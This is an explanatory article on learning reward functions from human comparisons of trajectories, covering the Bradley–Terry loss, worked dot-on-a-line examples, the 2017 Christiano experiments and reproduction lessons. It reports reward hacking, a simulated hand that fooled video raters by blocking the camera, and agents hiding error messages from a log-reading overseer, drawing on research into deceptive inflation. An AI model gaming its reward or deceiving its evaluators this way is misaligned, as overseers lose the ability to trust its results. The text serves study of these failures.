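# Learning reward functions from human comparisons of trajectories in simple goal-reaching tasks

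## How a reward function is fitted to comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. A programmer usually writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. In preference-based reward learning, a person instead watches hundreds of pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, and a statistical procedure finds a reward function that would explain the choices. The program then trains on that function. The method was developed in robotics and simulated control tasks, and developers of language models now use it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

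In a simple example task, a dot sits at a whole-number position on a line, and the target is position 0. At each moment the dot can step left, step right or stay put. The program that moves the dot is the agent, the dot's position is the state, and the three moves are the actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it observes, such as "step towards 0, then stay". Under that policy, a dot that starts at 3 moves through 2 and 1 to 0, then stays there until the attempt ends. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the part from 3 to 1.

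Suppose the reward at each position is minus its distance from the target, so the reward is −3 at position 3 and 0 at position 0. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of the rewards along it. Segment 3, 2, 1 has a return of −6, and segment 3, 3, 2, in which the dot stays at 3 for a step, has a return of −8. Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up, but the sums here do not. The true reward is the reward function that defines the task in an experiment. The learner never has access to it and receives only comparisons, each a judgement of which of two segments or trajectories is better.

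### Why compare

A reward for the dot takes one line of code. It is less clear what to write for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, the examples in Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought the method to large neural networks. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the person wanted. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017), Wirth, Akrour and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when the camera shows no dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up. They also point out that a reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, and that it is hard to balance the two. Some events call for an infinite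 penalty, which standard algorithms cannot handle. When several aims compete, someone has to decide how much weight each gets, without knowing the right weights.

The reward values people choose can be quite arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, point to a model of cancer treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. A doctor could readily say that one course of treatment went better than another, but would have no way to defend that number.

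Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from an expert's demonstrations and infers the reward function that the expert seems to be maximising. It needs an expert who can perform the task, which rules out, for example, controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), observe that a person who cannot demonstrate a task may still recognise the desired behaviour, or tell which of two attempts comes nearer to it. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, rank the options from most to least expertise required: attaching a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on the data behind today's language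 models, gives a similar reason for collecting comparisons of text, which is that people can judge which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, such as ratings out of ten, especially in tasks with continuous movement. However, a comparison supplies only one bit of information, whereas a demonstration supplies a whole trajectory of good actions, and people lose patience after a few hundred comparisons.

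Much of the early work was about that budget. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a simulated robot demonstrate a policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. An algorithm then fitted a score to the rankings, and a search procedure used the score to pick the next policy to demonstrate. Two of their three tests were goal-reaching tasks, which were getting from one corner of a 4 × 4 grid to the opposite corner and crossing a maze. A program stood in for the expert and favoured whichever policy came closer to the goal or got there sooner. Answers from a program that knows the true reward are called synthetic labels, and they appear throughout this literature. In the maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate without a learned score. On the small grid, the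 learned score didn't help. A search that only looked for novel behaviour found an optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, while the preference learner found one at about the 30th.

Over the next three years, several groups varied the method. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new demonstration by the expected usefulness of the expert's answer. It needed a couple of dozen rankings to learn a competent policy on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. Wilson and colleagues showed pairs of snippets instead of whole trajectories. Both snippets in a pair began from the same state, and in most tasks they were ten steps long; again a program answered. Fürnkranz and colleagues learned to rank actions, and allowed for pairs of trajectories that can't be ranked because each is better by a different criterion. *Programming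 by Feedback* added a model of the user's mistakes and a trial on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Christiano and colleagues describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as Akrour's, but they worked at a larger scale, with deep neural networks and much harder tasks. They also used clips of one or two seconds instead of Akrour's whole trajectories, which they estimated would have taken about ten times as much human time per comparison.

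### The formula and the loss

The thing to fit is a reward model, a function $\hat r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to each state $s$ and action $a$ and that takes the place of the true reward in training. It is usually a neural network, though for the dot a single adjustable number will serve. Write $\hat R(A)$ for the return of segment $A$ under the model, meaning the sum of $\hat r$ over the states and actions in the segment. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

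$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $A \succ B$ reads "$A$ is preferred to $B$". This is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores. The right-hand form, the logistic function of the difference in returns, is the easier one to read. If the two returns are equal the model predicts an even split. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent for the better segment, a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a difference of 5 more than 99.

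The predicted answer depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction as long as the segments have the same length. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the model's output to mean zero and a constant standard deviation before the agent trains on it. Multiplying every reward by 10, however, makes all the predicted answers more certain. The size of the rewards thus reflects both how consistently people answer and how much they care, and the formula cannot separate the two.

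Fitting requires a measure of how badly the model predicts the answers so far, and the standard one is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L \;=\; -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)\,\in\, D} \Big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) \;+\; \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons collected so far, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and the weights $\mu_A, \mu_B$ record the person's answer. If the person picks $A$, the weights are 1 and 0. A confident correct prediction then adds almost nothing to the loss, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. If the person calls the segments equally good, both weights are one half, and minimising the loss pulls the two returns together. Christiano and colleagues also allow the answer "can't compare" and drop those pairs from the data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula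 to whole trajectories and multiplies the probabilities of all the observed answers. Maximising that product is the same as minimising $L$.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still gives this formula as the general assumption behind reward models for language models, with two written replies in place of two segments. People's answers may not follow this curve, and Christiano and colleagues already allowed for some answers being given at random.

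### One update in numbers

In the dot example, suppose the reward model is $\hat r = -w \times \text{distance}$, where $w$ is the only adjustable number and starts at 0.5. The dot's distances are 3, 2, 1 in segment $A$ and 3, 3, 2 in segment $B$. These add up to 6 and 8, so the model's returns are $-6w$ and $-8w$. The return for $A$ is higher by $2w$, which is 1 at the start, so the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$.

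The person picks $A$. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. To reduce it, gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to $w$, which works out as

$$\frac{dL}{dw} \;=\; -\,(1 - P)\times 2 \;=\; -\,0.27 \times 2 \;=\; -0.54$$

The factor $1-P$ is the probability the model assigned to the answer that was not given, so an unexpected answer changes the model more than an expected one. The factor 2 is the difference in total distance between the segments. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77. The returns now differ by 1.54, the probability of the observed answer rises to 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.19. In a neural network, each weight likewise changes in proportion to $1-P$ times that weight's effect on the difference between the two returns.

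A second step on the same comparison raises $w$ to 0.95 and the probability to 0.87. Further steps would keep increasing $w$, because a larger $w$ always makes this one answer more probable under the model. Disagreement between answers gives $w$ a finite best value. If four people in five preferred $A$, the loss would be lowest at $w = 0.69$, where the model also predicts 80 per cent. When data are scarce, a single mistaken answer can badly distort the learned reward. If the person had picked $B$ at the outset, a first step of the same step size would have moved $w$ from 0.5 to −0.23. A negative $w$ rewards the dot for being far from the target, so an agent trained on it would move away.

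The result also depends heavily on the form of the model. The formula $\hat r = -w \times \text{distance}$ makes reward depend only on distance, so only the weight $w$ has to be learned. Suppose the model instead has a separate value for each position, all initially zero. Segment $A$ contains positions 3, 2 and 1, and segment $B$ contains 3, 3 and 2, so the difference between their returns is the value of position 1 minus the value of position 3. One training step of size 0.5 raises the value of position 1 to 0.25 and lowers that of position 3 to −0.25. Position 2 stays at zero because it cancels, and position 0, the target, stays at zero because neither segment visited it. An agent trained on these values would go to position 1 and stop there, one step short of the target. A neural network falls somewhere between the two models, because it extends what it has learned to states outside the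 data, but in ways that nobody chose.

### Acting, comparing, refitting, retraining

To correct the dot that stops short, we can ask a person to compare new segments of its behavior. Training includes some random moves, and one of them will eventually take the dot from position 1 to position 0. A person comparing the segment 1, 0, 0 with 1, 1, 1 picks the first. One more fitting step of the same size raises the reward for position 0 to 0.62 and lowers the reward for position 1 to −0.37. After retraining, the dot reaches position 0 if given enough time.

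Training runs in a loop. The agent acts under its current policy and produces trajectories, and a person compares pairs of segments cut from them. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The agent then trains on the revised model, which changes its behaviour and therefore the segments available for the next comparisons. Christiano and colleagues run these processes concurrently, with trajectories, answers and model parameters passing between them continuously. Because the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, they chose training algorithms that tolerate such changes. They also fit an ensemble of reward models and ask the person to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

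Comparisons need to be collected throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected synthetic labels only at the beginning, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. A reward model fitted to early, clumsy play has no data on the states the agent reaches as it improves. This difference between the states in the comparison data and those the trained agent visits is called distribution shift.

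The tutorial *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, published with the open-source library imitation, provides working code for the loop. It uses a pendulum that a motor must swing upright, with synthetic labels on segments of 100 steps. On the first 20 comparisons, the share of the answers that the reward model predicts correctly rises from 15 to 85 per cent over twelve passes through the data, and the loss falls from 3.79 to 0.23. By the end there are 200 comparisons, and on all 200 the accuracy is 96 per cent and the loss is 0.11.

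The pendulum agent did not improve. Its return under the true reward was about −1,200 in the first round and about −1,210 in the last. A new agent, trained from scratch on the finished reward model, did no better, with a return of −1,348 ± 114. The agents probably trained too little. The tutorial trains for only about a minute to keep the example short, and comments in the code recommend 60 rounds instead of 5, and 100,000 training steps for the new agent instead of 1,000. Accuracy on comparisons measures how well the reward model explains the answers, and it can rise to 96 per cent while the agent's behaviour stays the same. One cannot tell from these figures alone whether the agent trained too little or the reward model is wrong.

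### Reward hacking

A wrong reward model causes harm when an agent gets good at maximising it. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the reward being optimised but does poorly at what people wanted. The vacuum cleaner that hides the dirt is hacking a hand-written reward, and a learned reward can lead to the same kind of behaviour.

The dot can do it too. Suppose that every comparison so far shows the dot to the right of the target, at positions 1, 2 and 3, and that the reward model has come out as $-0.5 \times \text{position}$ instead of $-0.5 \times \text{distance}$. To the right of the target, position and distance are the same number. The two models agree on every comparison in the data, and no amount of further data of that kind would separate them. To the left of the target positions are negative, so this model pays the dot more the further left it goes. Over ten visited positions,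 starting from 3, the returns look like this:

| Policy | Return under the learned reward | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the target and stay | −3 | −6 |
| Wander between 1 and 3 (average distance 2) | −10 | −20 |
| Keep walking left, past the target | +7.5 | −27 |

An agent trained on the learned reward ends up in the last row. It may well look successful at first, because each improvement in walking left also brings the dot closer to the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe the same pattern in published experiments with larger systems, where the true reward rises with the optimised reward, then suddenly collapses while the optimised reward keeps rising.

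The same paper gives the first formal definition, under which two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in opposite order. One of its examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the robot's training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order of two choices, though it may treat unequal ones as equal. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although their true values are 1 and 2. A designer would be unlikely to guess that reversals begin only when a second room is left out. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, when the set includes every policy that can make random choices, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them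 is constant.

That theorem makes the definition very strict. Practically every learned reward is hackable, including many that train good agents, because a reward counts as hackable if a bad swap exists anywhere, even one that training would not find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test based on the outcome. It counts the result as reward hacking when the optimised policy gets less true reward than a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving under which the learned and true rewards are correlated. If the wandering dot is the base, the runaway dot is hacking over ten positions, where it scores −27 against the wanderer's −20. If the attempt ends after seven positions, the runaway scores −12 against −14, so it is not hacking by this test, although a dot that stopped at the target would have scored −6. For a task with an obvious goal, the outcome test therefore seems too lenient,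 and the looser wording at the start of this discussion, high on the reward being optimised and low on what was wanted, fits better.

Such wording is usable only when the intended behavior is clear, as it is in small goal-reaching tasks, and this clarity is their main attraction. It is easy to see that a dot has run past its target or that an arm is not touching the object it should touch. The true reward is also known, so the experimenter can measure the failure and determine whether it comes from the learned reward or from the agent's training. Tien and colleagues do this by training a second agent on the true reward and scoring both agents with the learned one. If the learned reward gives the badly behaved agent the higher score, as in the last row of the table, the fault lies in the reward and better training would not have helped.

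One can also inspect the reward model directly. For the dot, this means plotting reward against position. A correct model's reward peaks at the target, while the faulty model's reward follows a straight line past it. An arm in a plane has perhaps a dozen inputs, still few enough to vary one at a time and see which ones affect the reward. A model that reads whole pages of text has too many inputs to inspect this way.

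When the true reward is known, a program can answer the comparisons in place of people, and experimenters very often use one because it is fast and free. People can get bored, misread the instructions or judge a clip by something the experimenter never thought of, and a program that answers by the true reward avoids these errors. Results with synthetic labels can therefore show that a reward model goes wrong even when the answers are good, but not how much worse it might do with human answers.

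## The 2017 experiments: a simulated arm reaching for a target

Christiano and colleagues tested their algorithm on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. The robot task most like the dot on a line is Reacher, in which an arm with two joints moves in a flat plane. Each attempt starts with a target at a random position. The agent has 50 steps to bring the tip of the arm close to the target, and it moves the arm by applying a torque (turning force) at each joint. According to Gymnasium's *Reacher*, the task's documentation in a widely used software library, the reward at each step is the negative of the distance from the tip to the target, minus a small penalty for large torques.

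Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on torque because torque can't be seen in a video. That left the dot's reward in two dimensions. They also changed the tasks in which an attempt normally ends when the robot falls over, because an agent can learn from the ending alone that falling is bad. Instead, the attempt continues and falling reduces the reward, which the agent has to learn from the comparisons.

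### Who compared the clips

In the robot tasks, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds. Most of the raters were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, so 700 comparisons required less than an hour. One of the authors made the comparisons for Reacher and for Cheetah, a running robot, because time was short. The Reacher result is therefore weak evidence about what an untrained rater can teach.

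The written instructions for Reacher are to choose the clip in which a green dot on the arm is closer to a red dot, and to prefer a clip that keeps a middling distance throughout over one that is close half the time and distant the other half. The second rule doesn't match the true reward. Suppose one clip spends half its time at the target and half 10 cm away, while another stays 5 cm away. Their average distance is the same, so the true reward ranks them equal. A reward of minus the squared distance would favour the steady clip, with an average of −25 per step against −50, and so would a rater who follows the instructions. A careful person and a program that uses the true reward will therefore sometimes give different answers, even in this very simple task.

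Christiano and colleagues trained each robot on 700 human comparisons in one experiment and on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones in others. As a baseline, they also trained robots directly on the true reward. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task, where they did better.

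The synthetic results are averages of five runs, but each human result is a single run. Training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one and varied more between runs, so a single run could easily have been unusually good or bad. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, progress was irregular because one contractor didn't keep to the usual labelling schedule.

The researchers also taught Hopper to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. This took about 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, compares the result with backflips trained on a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand. The hand-written reward worked, but its flips were a lot less elegant than those learned from comparisons. There is no true reward to measure either version against, so this judgment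 is based on how the flips look in the videos.

### Additions to the basic fit

Christiano and colleagues built their method on the Bradley–Terry model and the cross-entropy loss, and added several techniques that had helped in early trials. The first was an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. The three models differed most where the comparisons provided little information. The agent trained on the average of the three models' rewards.

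Before averaging, the algorithm rescales each model's rewards separately. Without this step, a model whose rewards were ten times larger than the others' would dominate the average, even if it fit the human answers no better. In the robot tasks, the final reward has a standard deviation of 1.

Each model also has a held-out set, the 1/*e* of the comparisons (about 37 per cent) on which it does not train. A resample of this kind misses the same share of a large data set on average. If the loss is much higher on the held-out comparisons than on the training comparisons, the model has memorised particular answers. To counter this, the algorithm penalises large network weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

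Another addition concerns mistakes. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference between two segments grows. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the right answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers favour each segment, so the predicted probability becomes

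$$P'(A \succ B) \;=\; 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

which never goes above 95 per cent or below 5. Suppose the model gives $A$ a return 10 higher than $B$, and the person picks $B$. The plain formula makes the loss from this one answer 10, and fitting pulls hard on the weights to reduce it. With the allowance the loss is 3.0, and the pull is less than a thousandth as strong, so the fit treats the answer as a slip. In the dot example, where four people in five preferred the better segment, the best value of $w$ rises from 0.69 to 0.80, because the formula now attributes part of the disagreement to carelessness.

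The algorithm finds the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most by drawing ten times as many candidates as it needs and ranking them by how much the models' predictions vary. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives a simple version of the calculation. If a fraction $p$ of the models prefer the first segment, the variance of their votes is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they split evenly. With three models, this measure is coarse because it can take only two values, 0 for a unanimous vote and 2/9 for a two-to-one vote.

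Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random, possibly because the models' predictions often differ on nearly equal pairs, and comparing such pairs gives little information. *B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark with simulated raters, found that choosing uncertain pairs generally beat random choice, even though it produced more ties. The rule probably helps more often than it hurts, but the 2017 results are a reason to test it on each new task.

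Two further tests used 700 synthetic comparisons per robot. In one, a program supplied the exact total reward of each segment, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robots this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though an exact score carries far more information than a choice between two clips, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to fit. In the other test, single frames replaced clips, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. People also need a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

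### When the learned reward did better than the true one

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. This is surprising, because the program's answers came from the true reward and contained less information than it did. Christiano and colleagues suggest that shaping explains the result. Shaping means giving reward for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it, and their learned rewards tended to be positive for any behaviour that high reward usually followed.

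The dot shows how this can happen. Suppose the true reward is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. An agent that starts at position 3 and moves at random gets no reward, and so has nothing to learn from, until it reaches position 0. Now suppose we fit a separate value for each position to a comparison in which the segment 2, 1, 0 beats 3, 3, 2. The formula uses only the total for each segment, so the fit raises the values of positions 1 and 0 by the same amount, even though position 1 only comes before the target. An agent trained on these values is rewarded for approaching the target even if it has never reached it, although it takes further comparisons to make position 0 worth more than position 1.

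In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that the gain may instead come from small changes in reward scale, or from a bonus they used to keep the agent's actions varied. They ran no experiment to separate these explanations. Shaping also seems less likely to matter for Reacher, whose true reward already rises whenever the arm moves closer to the target.

The evidence is better for Ant, a four-legged robot, though it also comes from a single run. Raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The true reward included a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they taught scored higher than one trained on the game's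 own score. In both cases people supplied guidance that the programmed reward lacked, so these results don't show that comparisons convey a given reward better than the reward itself does.

### Comparisons gathered before training

The endless Pong rallies came from an experiment that changed when the comparisons were collected. Christiano and colleagues normally took a quarter of the robots' comparisons from an untrained policy and spread the rest over training, at a rate that had halved after two million steps. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the agents did poorly on several tasks, and the researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong the missing part was scoring, probably because a beginner loses nearly every point and the early clips contain few examples of winning one. The open-source implementation *rl-teacher*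 follows the normal pattern in its Reacher walk-through, where users can teach the arm to spin instead of reach, with 175 comparisons of random movement collected before training begins.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call this reward hacking in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the same work. They attribute it to situations without feedback, where the reward model can predict too much reward. Training makes such errors worse than they would be in ordinary prediction, because the agent moves towards states with overestimated rewards and away from those with underestimated ones. The overestimates therefore end up shaping its behaviour.

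In this experiment, a program that used the true reward gave all the answers and made no mistakes. The learned reward was still wrong, but later comparisons would have corrected it, because the program would have ranked a clip with a won point above a clip of another long rally.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's post describes another case, in which more comparisons would not have helped. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, and people mistook this for a grasp and preferred those clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The post includes a short animation of the failure but no count of how often it occurred.

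The reward model may have fitted the people's answers perfectly here. They preferred clips in which the hand covered the object, and the model would have kept predicting this correctly on any number of new comparisons from the same camera. The mistake was in the answers, unlike in Pong, where the answers were right but the model extended them wrongly to situations that the early clips didn't cover.

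In a task with a known goal, an experimenter can check whether a failure comes from the reward model or from the judge's limited view by having both the original judge and someone with a full view compare clips of the finished agent. If the two people agree but the reward model fails to predict their answers, the reward model is wrong and needs training on comparisons of this new behaviour. If the model predicts the judge's answers but the person with the full view disagrees, the judge needs a better view. Both problems can occur at once. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained with human comparisons never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

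In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically what happens when the person comparing attempts sees only part of the scene. In their model, the person sees a sequence of views, such as video frames, and forms a belief about what is really happening. The person then compares two attempts by the returns they expect under that belief, with random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The standard method treats those answers as if they were about the true states, so with enough comparisons it learns how good each attempt looks.

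Write $J$ for a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent return. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the policy's attempts, counting zero for any attempt that the judge doesn't overestimate, and let $E^-$ be the same for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} \;=\; J + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose training finds a policy with the highest possible apparent return, but not the highest true return. Compared with a policy that is truly the best but doesn't look the best, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. The judge therefore overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up true reward to make the judge underestimate it less. They prove that at least one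 must occur if the same state always produces the same view.

Suppose the hand gets a return of 10 for a real grasp and 0 for anything else, and the best available policy grasps the object in six attempts out of ten. If the judge recognises the failures, that policy's true and apparent returns both average 6. A hand that always hovers in front of the object has a true return of 0, but its apparent return is 10 if the judge is fooled every time. The judge overestimates the hovering policy by 10 and the best policy by 0, and this increase is deceptive inflation. A hand that grasps the object and then wastes time holding it up to the camera would be an example of overjustification.

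Co-author Scott Emmons told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that this definition of deception does not depend on what the agent knows or intends. An agent may find by trial and error that some movement earns approval, without any model of what the judge believes. This fits the hand well, since nothing in its training required it to represent a camera or a person.

Lang and colleagues show that telling the learning algorithm what the judge can and can't see sometimes repairs the method. They tested this on small software-installation tasks in which a simulated person reads only a log and the agent can hide error messages. In four settings the standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same in the log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the algorithm could not learn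 separate values for the two cases from any number of comparisons. The white lines in the grasping task avoided this problem by making a real grasp look different from a false one.

### Acrobatics from comparisons

Researchers have since applied the method to real machines. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used it to teach a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. They trained a policy in simulation on 1,000 human comparisons of 1.25-second clips. Collecting the comparisons and training the policy took 4 hours and 43 minutes in total. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone.

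Merk and colleagues mainly changed the ensemble, which had five reward models. The 2017 experiments used disagreement between the models only to help choose the questions. Merk and colleagues also included it in the preference formula, which moves the predicted answer closer to an even split when the models disagree about the two clips. During training, the agent gets extra reward in states where the models disagree, to encourage exploration. With 1,000 synthetic comparisons, their agents reached 88.4 per cent of the score of agents trained directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2 per cent for a standard version of the method. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

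The person who had written the reward function by hand also gave all the human answers. When this person had a preference, the hand-written reward matched it only 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards miss what people value in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing.

That may be right, but the figure probably overstates the problem. The algorithm selected many of the pairs because the reward models' predictions differed on them, and even two careful people might often disagree about such close pairs. Nobody asked the annotator the same questions twice or brought in a second annotator, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency. The hand-written reward also includes a penalty for jerky control commands, which a viewer can't see directly. Christiano and colleagues removed a similar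 torque penalty from Reacher, but the drone's penalty stayed in, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the annotator's criteria and those in the reward.

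## A dot that must move to the centre of a square

The 2017 system has many interacting parts, and a programming mistake in one of them can produce the same bad behaviour as a wrong reward. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project, and in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) he describes his mistakes and how he found them. He expected the work to take three months, but it took eight. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

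In his simplest task, a dot had to move to the centre of a square. A program with access to the true reward made every comparison, so human error can't explain any failure on this task. He then moved on to Pong, also with synthetic labels, and to Enduro, where the agent learned from human comparisons to stay alongside other cars.

The reward model received video clips, so it had to infer the dot's position from pixels. It used two copies of one neural network, with the same weights, to give each clip in a pair a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula then converted the difference between the scores into a predicted answer. The agent's reward came from the same network, after the same kind of rescaling as in the 2017 system.

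Training began with about 500 comparisons of clips from an agent that moved at random. The reward model trained on these for 200 passes before the agent started to learn. Without this pretraining, the agent would have started by maximising the arbitrary output of an untrained network. More comparisons came in while the agent learned. A run took about an hour on a machine with a graphics processor.

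Rahtz left out several of the 2017 additions, including the ensemble and the allowance for random answers, and still got all three tasks to work. He chose pairs of clips at random because early trials suggested this succeeded more often than choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagreed. The dot task provides little evidence about whether the allowance for random answers is useful, since its comparisons came from a program that knows the true reward and makes no mistakes.

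### Failures that accuracy did not reveal

After Rahtz finished the first version, training runs kept failing, and he spent a couple of months looking for the reason. The agent and the reward model are both trained on video frames, and programmers usually normalise such inputs by shifting and rescaling the pixel values so that they centre on zero and have a moderate spread. Rahtz had forgotten to do this for the reward model, and he had also made a mistake in the step that rescales the learned rewards. The reward model still predicted the comparisons well, and it took him a long time to think of looking closely at the rewards themselves.

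He discovered the missing normalisation almost by accident. Training went much better when he used the differences between successive frames as input, and he couldn't see why this mattered so much in a simple task. Subtracting one frame from the next sets every unchanged pixel to zero, including those in the background, and this clue led him to the problem. He was tempted to keep using frame differences, but this could have caused trouble later because a dot resting at the centre and a dot resting in a corner both produce a blank difference image. A reward model with no other input could not distinguish between them.

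Others have also failed to normalise observations. *muPRL* (2024), a tool for testing reinforcement-learning programs, includes this mistake in its list of real faults.

Another failure involved dropout, a common technique that switches off random units in a network at each training step to keep it from memorising the training data. While tidying his code, Rahtz noticed that dropout was switching off different units in the two copies of the network, so the same clip could get two different scores. When he corrected this, training stopped working completely, although prediction accuracy looked exactly the same. He doesn't explain why, but he may have chosen his other settings to suit the faulty version, or the extra noise may have kept the network from memorising particular clips.

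When Rahtz sat down to write final tests, he had trouble getting the dot task to train at all. He ran three more copies of the job that had originally worked, and only one succeeded. Results vary between runs because the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves are random. If one run in three succeeds on average, three runs will all fail 30 per cent of the time, and the chance of every run failing falls below 5 per cent only with eight runs. One failed run after a change to the code is therefore poor evidence that the change did harm. The same caution applies to the dropout correction, since Rahtz doesn't report how many runs he tried. With only three runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 90 per cent.

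Prediction accuracy can't reveal these problems because it only measures how often the preferred clip gets the higher total reward, not the size of the gap or what happens to the rewards afterwards. Suppose the learned rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. The rescaling step should divide them by 0.1 to give a standard deviation of 1. If a faulty calculation divides by 1 instead, the agent receives rewards that are ten times too small. The agent also gets a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, which then counts ten times as much relative to the reward. The dot may keep wandering at random even though the reward model predicts every comparison correctly.

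Rahtz doesn't explain exactly how the unnormalised pixels caused problems. The large, constant background values may have led the network to give nearly the same reward to every frame. Small differences in reward would be enough to rank whole clips, but would give the agent little to learn from at each step. Correct rescaling would have enlarged these differences, but his rescaling was also faulty.

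Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a similar problem can arise in language models. A reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly can still make training extremely slow if it gives almost equal rewards to all the replies that the untrained model is likely to write. The minimum training time they derive is proportional to the variance of those rewards raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The proof is about language models, so it applies to the dot only by analogy.

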